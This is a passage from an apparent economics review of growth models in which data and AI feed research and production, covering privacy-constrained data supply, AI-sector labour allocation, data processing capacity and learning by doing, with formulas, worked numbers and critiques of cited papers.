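Total data grow at n + g_d. Putting this into the general formula gives the balanced growth rate:

g = ω n / [(1−φ) ω + ξ (γ−1)]

The two cases above are both special cases of this. If γ is 1, each person's data stay constant, total data grow with the population at 1 percent, and growth is 2 percent. If γ is 2.5 and ω is 1.5, data per person fall by 1 percent a year, which cancels population growth, so total data stay constant and growth is 1 percent.

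The table applies the formula to three sets of values, all with ξ = 0.5, γ = 2.5 and ω = 1.5. The second row uses the paper's own numbers. The third replaces the paper's φ with Jones's rough estimate for the US economy. That estimate lies outside the range the paper allows, but the formula still works.

| | Growth if data per person stayed constant | Growth in the model | Data per person | Total data |
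|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.5, n = 1% | 2% | 1% | −1% | 0% |
| φ = 0.85, n = 2% (Cong, Xie and Zhang) | 13.3% | 3.1% | −3.1% | −1.1% |
| φ = −2, n = 2% | 0.67% | 0.57% | −0.57% | +1.4% |

Cong, Xie and Zhang note that total data use can grow while data per person fall, but with their numbers total data shrink by about 1 percent a year. The 13.3 percent in the second row also suggests that a φ of 0.85 is too high, since only the steady withdrawal of data brings growth down to a believable rate. With φ at −2, people's reluctance to sell data lowers annual growth by only about 0.1 percentage points.

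The paper's claim that growth rises with ξ when γ is above 1 needs correcting or at least explaining, because ξ is in the formula's denominator, so raising it lowers growth. In the second row, raising ξ from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers growth from 3.1 to 2.7 percent, because research then relies more on the input that is shrinking.

The paper also finds that growth is faster when ω, which it calls the severity of privacy concerns, is higher. Its explanation is that people demand more growth as compensation for lost privacy. A simpler explanation is that ω measures how steeply the privacy cost rises with the amount of data, so when ω is high, a small cut in data is enough to reduce the cost. If people disliked every leak twice as much, they would sell less data at every date, but the growth rate would not change.

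The decline in data therefore comes from consumers' preferences and their right to refuse a sale. In a version of the model where firms own the data and do not have to compensate anyone for lost privacy, Cong, Xie and Zhang find that data per person can grow in the long run.

How researchers use the data matters less. In *Creative destruction, human capital accumulation, and growth in a digital economy*, Liao, Qin and colleagues (2024) model an economy where researchers use data both to invent goods and to improve existing ones, and an improved version drives the old producer out of the market. Consumers have the same kind of preferences, and data per person again fall. With ω at 3 and the paper's other illustrative values, consumption per person in an ideally run economy grows by about 1.6 percent a year and data per person fall by 0.8 percent. Total data grow by about 1.2 percent because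 the population grows by 2 percent.

The analysis so far assumes that data last only one period. In an extension, Cong, Xie and Zhang let data accumulate and lose value at a constant rate, and conclude that growth remains similar. But a stock of data can't shrink faster than its contents lose value. If people cut the data they supply by 3 percent a year and old data lose only 1 percent of their value, the stock falls by at most 1 percent a year, and growth is faster than the original formula implies. The conclusion therefore holds for data that lose value quickly, such as data about fashions, but perhaps not for data that stay useful longer, such as data on how pedestrians move.

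#### Why growth still needs a growing population

If n is zero, the formula gives zero growth whatever the other parameters are. Wages rise in proportion to the number of varieties, while researchers' productivity rises only with N^φ, so when φ is below 1, each new variety costs more to invent than the last. In a growing population, each variety also finds more users, so inventors can afford the higher cost. When the population stops growing, the profit from a variety stops rising and research eventually becomes unprofitable.

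Adding data to a semi-endogenous growth model thus doesn't change its main conclusion, that long-run growth depends on population growth. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a model that doesn't include data.

#### The path to balanced growth

A poor economy may take a very long time to reach this long-run rate. People cannot sell data they have not generated, so Cong, Xie and Zhang assume that data per person cannot grow faster than consumption per person. An economy that starts with almost no growth therefore has little new data for research, and its research does little to raise growth. In their simulation, this delays balanced growth by almost 200 years.

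After the economy escapes, data per person rise quickly at first and then begin a long decline, while workers move from production into research to make up for the lack of data. The simulation is illustrative because the modellers chose the values of φ, ξ and ω themselves. Loosening privacy rules or improving digital infrastructure makes the escape happen sooner but does not change the long-run growth rate.

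### Using the same data in research and production

Cong, Wei and colleagues change two parts of this model. They let producers and researchers use the same data at the same time, and they set φ to exactly 1. The population is constant. The number of varieties then grows at the rate

g_N = θ D^ξ L^(1−ξ)

and a constant supply of data and researchers is enough to keep it growing for ever. Consumers in this model have a γ of 1, so data per person settle at a constant level and do not decline.

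Each producer's output is labour multiplied by D^η, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. With a constant split of labour between production and research, total output grows at

g_N / (σ−1) + η g_D

The first term is the contribution of research and the second is the direct contribution of data to production. In a poor economy, people sell all the data they generate, so data grow along with consumption and both terms are positive. As people get richer, the loss of privacy from selling more data outweighs the benefit, and g_D falls to zero. Using data in production still makes output higher but no longer makes it grow, so the only remaining growth comes from the research term.

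Cong, Wei and colleagues compare the uses in an ideally run economy with η at 0.1 and ξ at 0.5:

| Who uses the data | Growth rate of varieties | Data per person |
|---|---|---|
| Producers only | 0.910 | 0.71 |
| Researchers only | 2.910 | 8.99 |
| Both | 2.916 | 9.03 |

Adding production to research raises growth very slightly, because production gives people another reason to supply data, which researchers can also use. It also raises the level of output by about a quarter for a given number of varieties, since 9.03^0.1 is 1.25.

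The ranking in the table is more informative than the numbers. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a growth rate of 2.91 means the number of varieties grows by 291 percent a year, which no real economy could do. The modellers again chose the values of ξ and the privacy cost themselves.

Setting φ to 1 allows sustained growth without a growing population. Cong, Wei and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that semi-endogenous models wrongly predict zero growth when the population is constant. But a country with a constant population can use ideas from abroad or raise the share of its people who do research, so its growth does not show that φ is 1. If data and the number of researchers are both constant and growth starts at 2 percent, growth takes 1,000 years to halve with φ = 0.95, which makes it effectively permanent. It takes 100 years with φ = 0.5 and 17 years with φ = −2.

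The claim that data matter more in research than in production depends less on φ, but it also depends on ξ. If φ is below 1 and output is proportional to N, a one-percentage-point increase in data growth raises output growth by ξ/(1−φ) points through research and by η points through production. With φ and ξ at 0.5 and η at 0.06, research adds 1 point and production adds 0.06. Lowering φ to −2 reduces the research effect to 0.17 points, which is still larger than the production effect. But if φ is −2 and ξ is only 0.1, research adds just 0.03 points, and production matters more. A reliable estimate of ξ would therefore help settle the question more than another model would.

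Cong, Wei and colleagues also test a different assumption about privacy. In the main model, a person's privacy cost depends on how much data that person sells, not on how many firms use it. In the alternative, each additional firm adds its own risk of a leak, so the cost rises with the number of varieties. People then sell less and less data, and growth fades to zero even though φ is 1. Permanent growth in this model therefore requires that past inventions keep helping researchers in full and that new firms do not keep adding to the privacy cost.

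### When data also improve quality

In *Data-Driven Innovation and Growth* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2024), data help both to invent new varieties and to improve the quality of existing ones. A shoe company, for example, might learn from its customers' data that people want a kind of shoe nobody makes, or that a sole wears out too soon.

Improvements arrive at random. More data make an improvement more likely and also make it larger, and each improvement is proportional to the average quality of all goods. With l for the research labour working on each variety, average quality grows at the rate

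g_Q = θ × l^b × D^a

where a combines the effect of data on the chance of an improvement with their effect on its size. Li and colleagues set b at 0.7 and a at 0.1, so doubling the data speeds up quality growth by about 7 percent, for example from 3 percent a year to 3.2.

A new variety requires a fixed amount of "effective labour", which firms make from data with a weight of ψ (psi) and from ordinary labour with a weight of 1−ψ. With more data, fewer people can do the job. The number of varieties therefore grows slightly faster than the population:

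g_N = n + [ψ/(1−ψ)] × g_D

Income per person grows at (g_N + g_Q)/(σ−1). If the population grows by 2 percent, quality grows by, say, 3 percent and σ is 4, then data grow by just over 2 percent, varieties by 2.3 percent and income per person by about 1.8 percent. Without the data term in the equation for varieties, income per person would grow by about 1.7 percent.

If the population is constant, the number of varieties almost stops growing, but Li and colleagues prove that quality keeps improving. Quality improves faster if the population grows, because more people generate more data. Here the returns to past varieties are zero, since earlier varieties do not make the next one easier to invent. Growth is permanent because a given research effort raises quality by the same percentage however high it already is, which means the returns to past quality are in effect 1.

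The model also needs what economists call a knife-edge condition, meaning that two quantities must be exactly equal:

a/b = ψ/(1−ψ)

New varieties spread researchers more thinly, which slows quality growth, while more data speed it up. The two effects cancel only if data have the same importance relative to labour in both kinds of research. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.7, this requires ψ = 0.125. If ψ is higher, varieties multiply too quickly and quality growth fades, and if it is lower, quality growth keeps accelerating.

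A near miss slows quality growth only gradually. If data grow by 2 percent a year and the split of labour stays the same, quality growth takes more than 400 years to halve when ψ is 0.2. It takes about 60 years when ψ is 0.5, the weight that Cong, Xie and Zhang give data in inventing varieties.

The assumption about quality is harder to defend. The model builds on an earlier one by Dinopoulos and Thompson which, like Young's, works only if research productivity stays constant within each product line, but Bloom and colleagues found that it falls. Data would have to offset that decline for quality to keep growing as the model assumes, and Li and colleagues do not test whether it does. With an exponent of only 0.1, data would need to grow by roughly 50 percent a year to offset a 5 percent annual fall in research productivity, which is the rate Bloom and colleagues estimate for crop yields.

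## An AI sector that makes the technology

In the models so far, data go straight into research or production. In practice, people first have to clean the data and build the software that learns from them. When economists model this work as a separate sector, AI becomes a product with a price, and the firms that make it compete with laboratories and other employers for the same skilled people. Whether the sector keeps an economy growing depends largely on where those people work.

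### Data managers and analysts

Abis and Veldkamp (2021), in *The Changing Economics of Knowledge Production*, divide the work inside a firm into two stages. Data managers buy, clean and organise raw data, which gives the firm a stock of processed data, D. Analysts combine that stock with their own labour to produce knowledge, such as a forecast of a company's earnings. The analysts' equation appeared earlier: knowledge = B × D^α × L^(1−α). The data managers' equation is

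D_(t+1) = (1 − δ) D_t + L_D^β

where L_D is the number of data managers and δ is the share of the stock that loses its value each month. Abis and Veldkamp put β at about 0.55, so doubling the number of data managers yields 46 percent more new data. With a constant staff, D stops growing once the new data only replace what has gone out of date.

Analysts using older statistical methods and analysts using machine learning can work on the same data, D, but α may differ between the two groups. The higher α is, the more slowly the returns to extra data diminish. The study aims to estimate α for each group.

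Firms do not publish D, and nobody measures knowledge directly, so Abis and Veldkamp inferred both from hiring and pay in US investment management. They sorted about 309,000 job advertisements from 2010 to 2018 by the words in them. An advertisement that mentions machine learning ten times and a statistics degree once counts as an AI job. They then adjusted for unfilled vacancies and departures to estimate the number of data managers and analysts at each firm. The equation above gives the flow of new data from these numbers. For the stock of data that firms already had in 2015, they chose the amount that best explains later hiring, since a firm with a lot of data has more reason to employ analysts.

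Salaries provide the rest, because a firm hires analysts until one more would add only as much value as their salary. With this production function, the analysts' total pay is therefore a fraction 1−α of the value of their knowledge. Firms that pay more to AI analysts also have more data, and the relationship is about a fifth steeper than for analysts who use older methods. This difference in slope separates the two values of α.

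| Value that data lose each month | α, older methods | α, machine learning | Fall in analysts' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.690 | 0.916 | 23 points |
| 3% (main estimate) | 0.816 | 0.867 | 5 points |
| 10% | 0.640 | 0.690 | 5 points |

In the main estimate, analysts receive $18.40 of every $100 of knowledge when they use older methods and $13.30 when they use machine learning. The rest goes to the owners of the data, who pay the data managers out of it. The journal version, Abis and Veldkamp (2024), also reports a 5 percent decline in labour's share, meaning 5 percentage points, or more than a quarter of what analysts used to receive. If data and analysts cost the same as before, a firm that switches to machine learning will want about 47 percent more data per analyst.

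Historians estimate that capital's share of income rose by 5 to 20 percentage points during industrialisation, so Abis and Veldkamp place their 5-point change at the lower end of that range. The analogy is weak, because it compares one technology in one industry with a century of change in whole economies. Only about one in seven analysts in the sample had AI skills by the end of 2018, so the 5 points are mostly a prediction of what will happen if the rest switch.

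How fast data lose value makes a large difference, but the evidence is thin. The 3 percent monthly rate comes from an accounting convention that writes off data warehouses over 36 months. Data on company earnings lose between 58 and 91 percent of their value in a year, which is 7 to 18 percent a month with compounding. Abis and Veldkamp give 5 to 7.5 percent, apparently by dividing by twelve. They reply that data managers mostly build systems that collect new data automatically, and that these systems age more slowly than the data. The gap between the methods is still 5 points at 10 percent a month, but a simpler regression on part of the same data gives α values of 0.819 and 0.846, which halves the gap.

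AI did not shrink the workforce in these years. The number of AI analysts rose from 350 to 4,537, but this accounted for only about 35 percent of the growth in analyst jobs. People with the older skills filled the rest. The estimated value of the industry's data rose from about $320 billion to $400 billion.

Using these values of α for research in general would be a mistake. Jones and Tonetti's η of 0.06 implies that doubling a firm's data raises its output by 4 percent, whereas an α of 0.867 implies that doubling the data raises knowledge by 82 percent. The two figures measure different things, since a unit of knowledge here is whatever earns an investment firm one dollar, and some of those dollars are losses to other investors.

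### Gersbach, Komarov and von Maydell's AI sector

Machine learning simply arrives in that model, as a higher α, and nobody has to make it. Gersbach, Komarov and von Maydell (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence as Self-Learning Capital*, give AI its own sector, alongside a sector for applied research and one for final goods. Their model, which von Maydell (2024) later included in a dissertation at ETH Zurich, has two central equations:

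M_t = A_(t−1)^q × (1 + θ_M l_M)

A_t = A_(t−1) × (1 + θ_A l_A + ψ l_M)

M is the level of AI and A is the stock of ideas from research. The paper uses A for AI and R for research, so its equations look different. l_M and l_A are the shares of the workforce in AI and in research, and the two θ's measure how productive those workers are. If there are several AI firms, each firm's M depends only on its own workers.

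The term A^q represents what AI learns from use. Each research result opens up another application in which AI can improve, but with diminishing returns, so q lies between 0 and 1. The model has no separate symbol for data, because A stands in for the experience that AI gathers, and it leaves out computing power. The term ψ l_M represents the know-how that spills over from AI developers to researchers.

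Final goods come from capital, production workers (l), ideas and AI:

Y = K^0.3 × (l + b_A A + b_M M)^0.7

The expression in the bracket is a sum, so AI can replace workers or ideas at a fixed rate. In the paper's numerical example, a unit of AI does the work of nine production workers (b_M = 9) and a unit of ideas does the work of one and a half (b_A = 1.5).

The population is constant, and people differ in the work they can do. In the example, 60 percent can work only in production, 30 percent are high-skilled and can also work in AI or research, and 10 percent are entrepreneurs, who can do all three kinds of work and also own the five AI firms.

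### Five allocations and four tipping points

Each skilled person chooses the job with the highest income. A production worker adds 1 to the bracket. A researcher adds b_A θ_A A, which rises in proportion to A, the stock of ideas. An AI developer adds b_M θ_M A^q divided by the number of AI firms, which rises more slowly.

AI firms have some market power, so they pay developers only part of the value the developers add. That fraction is (σ−1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the firms' products. When σ is 1.8, developers receive 44 percent. Entrepreneurs who work in their own firms also receive the other 56 percent, as profit.

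The table applies these formulas to the example's parameters, with income in multiples of the production wage. For entrepreneurs in AI, income here means the extra profit their work brings in.

| A | Entrepreneur in AI | High-skilled worker in AI | Either in research | Where skilled people work | Growth of A per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | All in production | 0% |
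| 0.0001 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 | Entrepreneurs in AI, high-skilled in production | 3% |
| 0.05 | 5.9 | 2.6 | 0.2 | All in AI | 12% |
| 2 | 12.4 | 5.5 | 9.0 | Entrepreneurs in AI, high-skilled in research | 93% |
| 4 | 14.3 | 6.3 | 18.0 | All in research | 120% |

An economy in the top row stays there, because with nobody working in AI or research, A cannot grow and AI never becomes worthwhile. Gersbach and colleagues therefore have to assume that the economy starts with enough ideas. They mention publicly funded basic research as one way to make AI worthwhile sooner.

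Entrepreneurs move into AI once A passes about 0.000007. High-skilled workers get no share of the profits, so they need a higher wage to follow, and they move when A reaches about 0.0004. Nobody is doing research at this stage, but A still grows because developers pass on what they know. When A reaches about 1.1, research pays high-skilled workers more than AI does, and they switch. Entrepreneurs don't switch until A is about 3, because they lose part of their profits when they leave AI.

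When the high-skilled workers who develop AI leave the sector, M falls by almost a quarter in the example, until faster growth of ideas makes up for the loss. Gersbach and colleagues also argue that people stay in AI too long, and they propose a tax on AI to move them sooner (see the section on markets).

The order of the moves is more informative than their timing. In the paper's simulation, the four moves happen in periods 2, 4, 33 and 37. But the simulation starts with A at 0.05, far above the first two tipping points, so by the paper's formulas high-skilled workers should enter AI as soon as entrepreneurs do. The simulation also sets θ_M at 6 and θ_A at 3, although the model requires both to be below 1 and θ_A to be the larger. Ideas end up growing by 120 percent a period because of these values.

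### AI that improves without AI workers

Once everyone has left the AI sector, l_M is zero and the equation for AI reduces to M_t = A_(t−1)^q. AI still improves because researchers keep adding to A, which gives AI more to learn from.

Suppose θ_A l_A is 0.02 and q is 0.5. Ideas then grow by 2 percent a period, and AI grows by 1.02^0.5 − 1, or about 1 percent. If A rises from 100 to 102, M rises from 10 to 10.10 one period later.

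Output and capital eventually grow by 2 percent a period, as ideas do, but AI accounts for less and less of this growth. With the example's values for b_A and b_M, AI makes up 37 percent of the bracket in the production function when A is 100, 18 percent a hundred periods later, and 8 percent after another hundred.

By then the AI firms pay no wages. They sell self-improving software at a constant price, and their profits grow by 1 percent a period. Because the economy grows by 2 percent, their profits halve relative to total output about every 70 periods. This is an odd result for a paper that opens with the soaring revenues of Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft. Production workers fare even worse, because their wage stops rising while researchers' wages grow by 2 percent a period.

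Gersbach and colleagues call the complete disappearance of AI jobs "quite stark" and attribute it to assumptions made to keep the mathematics manageable. They suggest that the model could require a minimum of human labour in the AI sector. This would keep some people in AI, but it would change the growth rates only to the extent that it left fewer people for research.

### Whether AI or research drives the growth

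Research drives long-run growth in this model, and AI only raises the level of income. If AI vanished from the end state, output would fall, but it would still grow by 2 percent a period in the long run. If the researchers vanished and nobody replaced them, A would stop growing, M would stop one period later, and so would the economy.

The phrase "self-learning" can mislead, because M depends on past research, not on past AI. However long people use an AI system, it does not improve unless the stock of ideas grows. M also does not appear in the equation for A, so although AI learns from research, researchers who use AI find no more ideas as a result. The model therefore lacks the mechanism that most people have in mind when they expect AI to raise growth, which is that AI will help to make discoveries.

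AI developers matter in the early stages because of what they teach researchers. While all skilled people work in AI, this spillover, ψ, is the only source of new ideas. If ψ were zero, A would not grow, research would never become attractive, and all skilled people would stay in AI.

Growth lasts in the end state because the equation for A uses Romer's assumption that φ, the returns to past ideas, equals 1. If φ were below 1, which the evidence from Bloom and colleagues supports, growth would fade without a growing workforce.

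A lower φ could reverse the flow of workers. Research pay would then vary in proportion to A^φ and AI pay in proportion to A^q. People leave AI for research in the long run only if φ is greater than q, which is always true when φ is 1 and q is below 1. With the φ of 0.8 estimated for computer chips, they would still leave if q were 0.5. With the φ of −2 that Jones suggests for the US economy, research pay would fall as ideas accumulated, and skilled people would end up in AI. Gersbach and colleagues choose q rather than estimating it, so their model cannot show which way people would move.

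The result also depends on treating AI and ideas as perfect substitutes in production. If their elasticity of substitution were 1 and they had equal weights, 2 percent growth in ideas and 1 percent growth in AI would make their combined contribution grow by 1.5 percent. Slow progress in AI would then hold back growth permanently. If the elasticity were below 1, AI's slower growth would be the limiting factor, and overall growth would fall towards 1 percent. Improving AI would then be valuable enough that at least some developers would probably stay.

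### AI that needs constant upkeep

Developers would also have a reason to stay if AI systems got worse without them. Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, model people who evaluate AI output, write marking schemes for it, deal with exceptions and correct errors. Their work adds to a stock of AI capability, part of which goes out of date each year:

M_(t+1) = (1 − δ) M_t + θ L_M

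For example, a software update may break the tests that a firm relied on, customers may start asking new kinds of questions, or a change in the law may alter what counts as a good answer. In Gersbach and colleagues' model, AI without workers keeps improving, but in this model it decays towards zero.

Output is proportional to M^μ, where μ (mu) measures how much AI capability matters, and to the labour in ordinary production raised to a power, say 2/3. If workers are free to move between the two kinds of job, the share of them who work on AI settles at

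s = μδ / [μδ + (2/3)(r + δ)]

where r is the interest rate. Take μ at 0.05 and r at 5 percent. If a fifth of AI capability goes out of date each year, 5.7 percent of all workers maintain it. If only a twentieth does, the share is 3.6 percent. It is zero only if nothing ever goes out of date. Ansari and colleagues put the long-run share at 5 to 7 percent in what they call a conservative calibration.

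The parameter θ, which measures how productive these workers are, does not appear in the formula. If each of them became ten times as productive, there would be ten times as much AI capability and just as many people maintaining it. Under the Cobb-Douglas form, having ten times as much capability makes one more unit of it worth a tenth as much relative to output, which exactly offsets the workers' higher productivity. With a different elasticity of substitution, the share would change with their productivity.

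A more basic objection is that only people can add to M in this model. If AI systems could write the marking schemes and check each other's work, AI could need constant upkeep but few human workers. Ansari and colleagues assume that human judgement remains necessary, and they propose ways to measure how fast capability goes out of date, such as tracking errors after each software release. Until someone makes these measurements, 5 to 7 percent is little more than an illustration.

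Even with a permanent AI workforce, output also stops growing if the number of workers is constant, because M settles at a level where new work only offsets the decay. If a fifth of the capability went out of date each year, maintaining it would permanently occupy 5.7 percent of the workforce.

Chang and colleagues' model of AI-generated data, described earlier, combines features of both. AI builds on itself, but the stock of AI-generated data would shrink if the AI workers left. With the paper's ζ of 0.25, a permanent 10 percent increase in AI workers eventually raises the stock by about 14 percent, because each addition makes the next one easier. The model also includes a large fixed cost that an AI firm must pay before it can supply anything, which fits the industry better than Gersbach and colleagues' assumption that AI firms pay only for labour.

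### The capacity to process data

Another possibility is that AI matters for growth less as a product than as a better way of turning data into ideas. Pekkarinen (2026), in *Data processing growth model*, a short paper from the University of Vaasa in Finland, separates this ability from the ability to collect data and the ability to keep them usable. Output per worker is proportional to A^ν, where ν (nu) measures how much ideas raise productivity. The other two equations are

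dA/dt = D^ξ L^λ − δA

dD/dt = κY + ρD

Researchers, L, turn data into ideas, and ideas become obsolete at rate δ. Pekkarinen calls the exponents ξ and λ together data-processing capacity. Each unit of output generates κ units of new data. The retention rate ρ is negative if old data lose their value and positive if they become more useful over time, perhaps because people organise them better.

On a balanced growth path, ideas grow at the rate ξ g_D + λn, where g_D is the growth rate of data and n is the growth rate of the workforce. This is much like the formula for new varieties in the previous section with φ set to zero, but the account of where the growth of data comes from is new.

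If processing is strong, data and output grow together. More data produce more ideas, ideas raise output, and output generates more data. Output per person then grows at

g = ν n (ξ + λ) / (1 − νξ)

If processing is weak, output cannot keep up with the stock of data. Newly generated data become negligible beside the old ones, data grow at the rate ρ, and

g = ν (ξρ + λn)

Pekkarinen illustrates this with ν and λ at 0.75, n at 1 percent and ρ at 3 percent. The economy switches from weak to strong processing when ξ reaches about 0.64. Growth is 1.0 percent a year if ξ is 0.2, 1.7 percent if it is 0.5, and 2.9 percent if it is 0.8.

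Neither growth formula contains κ. If every firm doubled the number of records it kept per unit of output, income would be higher, but long-run growth would be the same. Better retention raises growth only in the weak case, where the effect is proportional to ξ. Raising ρ from 3 to 4 percent adds 0.15 percentage points to growth if ξ is 0.2 and 0.38 points if ξ is 0.5.

Pekkarinen presents the economy's ability to grow without a growing population as an advantage. This happens only when ρ is positive, meaning that the stock of usable data expands for ever at a rate set outside the model, even if nobody collects anything new. Solow's model got lasting growth from technology in much the same way. Better organisation can make old records more useful, but it is hard to see how it could do so by 3 percent a year indefinitely. If data lose value with age, ρ is negative, the strong case applies,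 and growth depends on population.

Pekkarinen also suggests that research productivity has fallen because data have accumulated faster than people's capacity to process them, but the paper does not test this. US research productivity has been falling since the 1930s, long before firms had more data than they could handle, so a shortage of processing capacity can explain at most the later part of the decline.

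This model has no AI sector, since ξ and λ are fixed numbers that nobody produces. It can still give a rough estimate of how growth would change if the shift that Abis and Veldkamp measured applied to all research. If ξ rises from 0.816 to 0.867, with λ set to 1−ξ as in their equation, ν held at 0.75, n held at 1 percent and ρ at zero, growth in output per person rises from 1.9 to 2.1 percent a year. A permanent gain of 0.2 percentage points would be valuable, but the estimate assumes that laboratories resemble investment firms. If the population were constant, growth would be zero both before and after the change.

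## Learning by doing: data as a by-product of activity

In most of the models so far, firms pay people to do research or to build AI. But people also learn how to make things by making them. Production can generate data in the same way, as when a delivery van with a camera records the road even if no one plans to study the footage. If more output brings more data, and more data raises output, growth can reinforce itself, though economists disagree about how far this can go.

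### Learning without research

Arrow (1962), in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, based a theory of growth on learning from experience. One of his examples was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, which made no new investment for 15 years but still raised its output per hour of work by close to 2 percent a year, or about a third in total. Geanakoplos notes in *Arrow’s “Learning by Doing” and Complexity Economics* that Solow and others had treated technological progress as a function of time, much like Moore's law. Arrow made it depend on experience, which he measured by the economy's total investment to date.

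Romer's inventors give up wages they could earn elsewhere in return for the profits from a patent. A shipyard that learns by doing, by contrast, gives up nothing, because it would have built the ships anyway, and it cannot stop other yards from copying what it learns. Young (1993), in *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing*, points out that theories of research therefore focus on the reward for inventing as a cause of growth, while theories of learning by doing focus on which goods a country produces.

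The basic equation is A = E^b, where E is accumulated experience and b says how much experience helps. Suppose output is A × L and each unit of output adds a unit of experience. In the long run experience grows as fast as output, so it grows at g + n, where g is the growth rate of A and n that of the workforce. The equation also requires g = b(g + n), which gives

g = bn / (1−b)

If b is 1/3 and the workforce grows by 1 percent a year, output per worker grows by 0.5 percent a year. Arrow's version, which uses investment in place of output, leads to the same formula. If b is below 1, growth again stops when the population stops growing.

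The best-known estimates of b come from shipyards in the Second World War. For one type of cargo vessel, the Liberty ship, each doubling of the number built cut the hours of work per ship by 12 to 24 percent, which makes b roughly 0.2 to 0.4. *Perspectives on learning by doing and learning by investing* (Groth, 2016) reports that figures for aircraft production suggest about 1/3. What one industry learns may also help others, so b could be higher for a whole economy. Groth guesses that it is at most about 2/3, and a b of 2/3 would give growth of 2 percent a year in the example. These estimates probably exaggerate the effect of experience, because a product that becomes cheaper for some other reason also sells more.

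### Why learning from experience runs out

A more serious problem is that people have always produced things, so by this formula productivity should have risen throughout history. Young gives examples of long periods when it did not. For millennia, European farmers used a harness that choked their horses, until the Avars brought a better one in the sixth century. China stopped making technical progress in the thirteenth century, although its population increased enormously over the next 600 years. With b at 1/3, even a fourfold increase in population should have doubled output per worker.

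Young concludes that workers can learn only a limited amount from any one process. They learn quickly when it is new, then more slowly, and perhaps eventually not at all. In a study he cites of 50 years of British steel-rail production, learning had no detectable effect in the last 25 years. Groth likewise reports that gains within a single production line tend to gradually stop. Arrow held that people learn by trying to solve problems, and that they soon learn little more by repeating the same one.

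Jovanovic (1995) also concludes that invention is the source of long-run growth, but notes that learning has raised productivity by several hundred percent in some activities. Learning can therefore greatly affect the level of income even if it cannot sustain growth alone.

In Young's own model, invention and learning depend on each other. New products start out worse than the old ones, and experience makes them competitive. James Watt improved the steam engine in 1765, but waterwheels and turbines still supplied 48 percent of the power in US manufacturing in 1869. If inventing is cheap or the market is large, invention outpaces learning, so the speed of learning sets the growth rate and a research subsidy does not change it. If inventing is expensive or the market is small, nobody invents, and learning stops once people have mastered the existing goods.

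### When data grow with output

Data allow experience to feed into research directly. In the model of Cong, Xie and Zhang, researchers combine data with labour to invent new varieties, and the number of varieties grows at

g = [ξ g_D + (1−ξ) n] / (1−φ)

where ξ is the weight of data in research and φ the returns to past ideas. People in that model sell less data as they get richer. Suppose instead that firms record everything, and that each unit of output leaves behind the same amount of data. Total output grows at g + n, so data do too. Replacing g_D with g + n gives (1−φ)g = ξg + n, and therefore

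g = n / (1−φ−ξ)

With φ = 0.3, ξ = 0.4 and n = 1 percent, output per person grows by 0.01/0.7, or 1.4 percent, a year if data only keep pace with the population. If data grow with output, it grows by 0.01/0.3, or 3.3 percent. The difference builds up in rounds. Growth of 1.4 percent in output per person makes data grow 1.4 points faster, which adds 0.8 points to growth. That extra growth produces more data, which add almost 0.5 points, and each later round adds less as growth approaches 3.3 percent.

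An economy would approach its new growth rate slowly. If data have only kept pace with the population and then start to grow with output, economic growth rises from 1.4 to about 1.6 percent after 20 years and takes about 120 years to reach 2.4 percent, halfway to the new rate.

The result is also very sensitive to φ:

| φ | ξ | Data keep pace with population | Data grow with output |
|---|---|---|---|
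| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0% | Growth keeps accelerating |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| −2 | 0.4 | 0.33% | 0.38% |

In the top row, φ and ξ add up to 1, so the formula divides by zero. A constant population is then enough for permanent growth, and a growing population makes growth speed up without limit. In the bottom row, which uses Jones's rough estimate of φ for the US economy, the loop adds only 0.05 percentage points a year, because ideas get harder to find so quickly that the extra data hardly help.

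Data also probably do not grow in proportion to output. Much of the growth in income per person comes from better goods, and a car that is twice as valuable does not record twice as much footage. If each 1 percent of growth in output per person brought only 0.5 percent more data per person, long-run growth in the main example would be 2 percent instead of 3.3 percent. Data have grown much faster than output in recent decades, but part of that growth was a one-time gain from firms starting to record things they used to ignore.

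### Data that improve forecasts

The formula assumes that data go into research, but most firms collect data to run their business better. Two models from June 2026, which share an author, Maryam Farboodi of MIT, reach opposite conclusions about the consequences.

In *A Model of the Data Economy*, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026) develop the forecasting model mentioned earlier, in which every sale produces more data. A firm's output is worth less the further its choice of product is from the best one. The best choice has a part that changes gradually, which data help to predict, and a random part that nobody can predict.

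In this model, a firm with little data can get stuck at a small size, because it makes poor products, sells little and so collects little new data. Once it passes a certain size, better products bring more sales and more data, and it grows quickly until extra data brings less benefit. A new firm may therefore sell at a loss for a while to collect data. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this with Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it made a profit. A free app is an extreme case, since the firm gets only data from its users in return. A firm that accepts losses to get data is investing, much as if it were paying for research, so data is less of an accidental by-product here than experience was in Arrow's model.

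The benefit tails off partly because data go stale. As described earlier, a firm's knowledge is its precision, Ω, or 1 divided by the variance of its forecast error. Farboodi and Veldkamp show that the fraction of this knowledge that a firm loses each period is

1 − 1 / (ρ² + s²Ω)

where ρ measures how much of today's situation carries over and s² is the variance of new changes. In the earlier example of mailing addresses, ρ is 1 and s² is 0.01. A firm with a precision of 10 then loses 9 percent of its knowledge each period, but a firm with a precision of 100 loses half, because someone who knows the current situation almost exactly has more to lose when it changes. Holding precision at 50 takes about 17 units of new information per period, and holding it at 100 takes 50. Twice the knowledge thus needs three times the data.

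Even data that never went stale could not sustain growth in this model. Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that growth could last only if a perfect forecast made output infinite and nothing that matters for production were truly random. Neither condition is plausible. For example, a shoe company that knew exactly what every customer wanted next month would still sell a finite number of shoes.

They then use the errors in US companies' sales forecasts to estimate how much GDP could still gain from data. Without any data, GDP would have been 12 percent lower in 2003 and 22 percent lower in 2018. With infinite data, it would have been almost 30 percent higher in 2003, but only 12 percent higher in 2018. Firms had apparently achieved less than a third of the possible gain from data by 2003 and about two thirds by 2018. The remaining 12 percent equals less than six years of growth at 2 percent a year.

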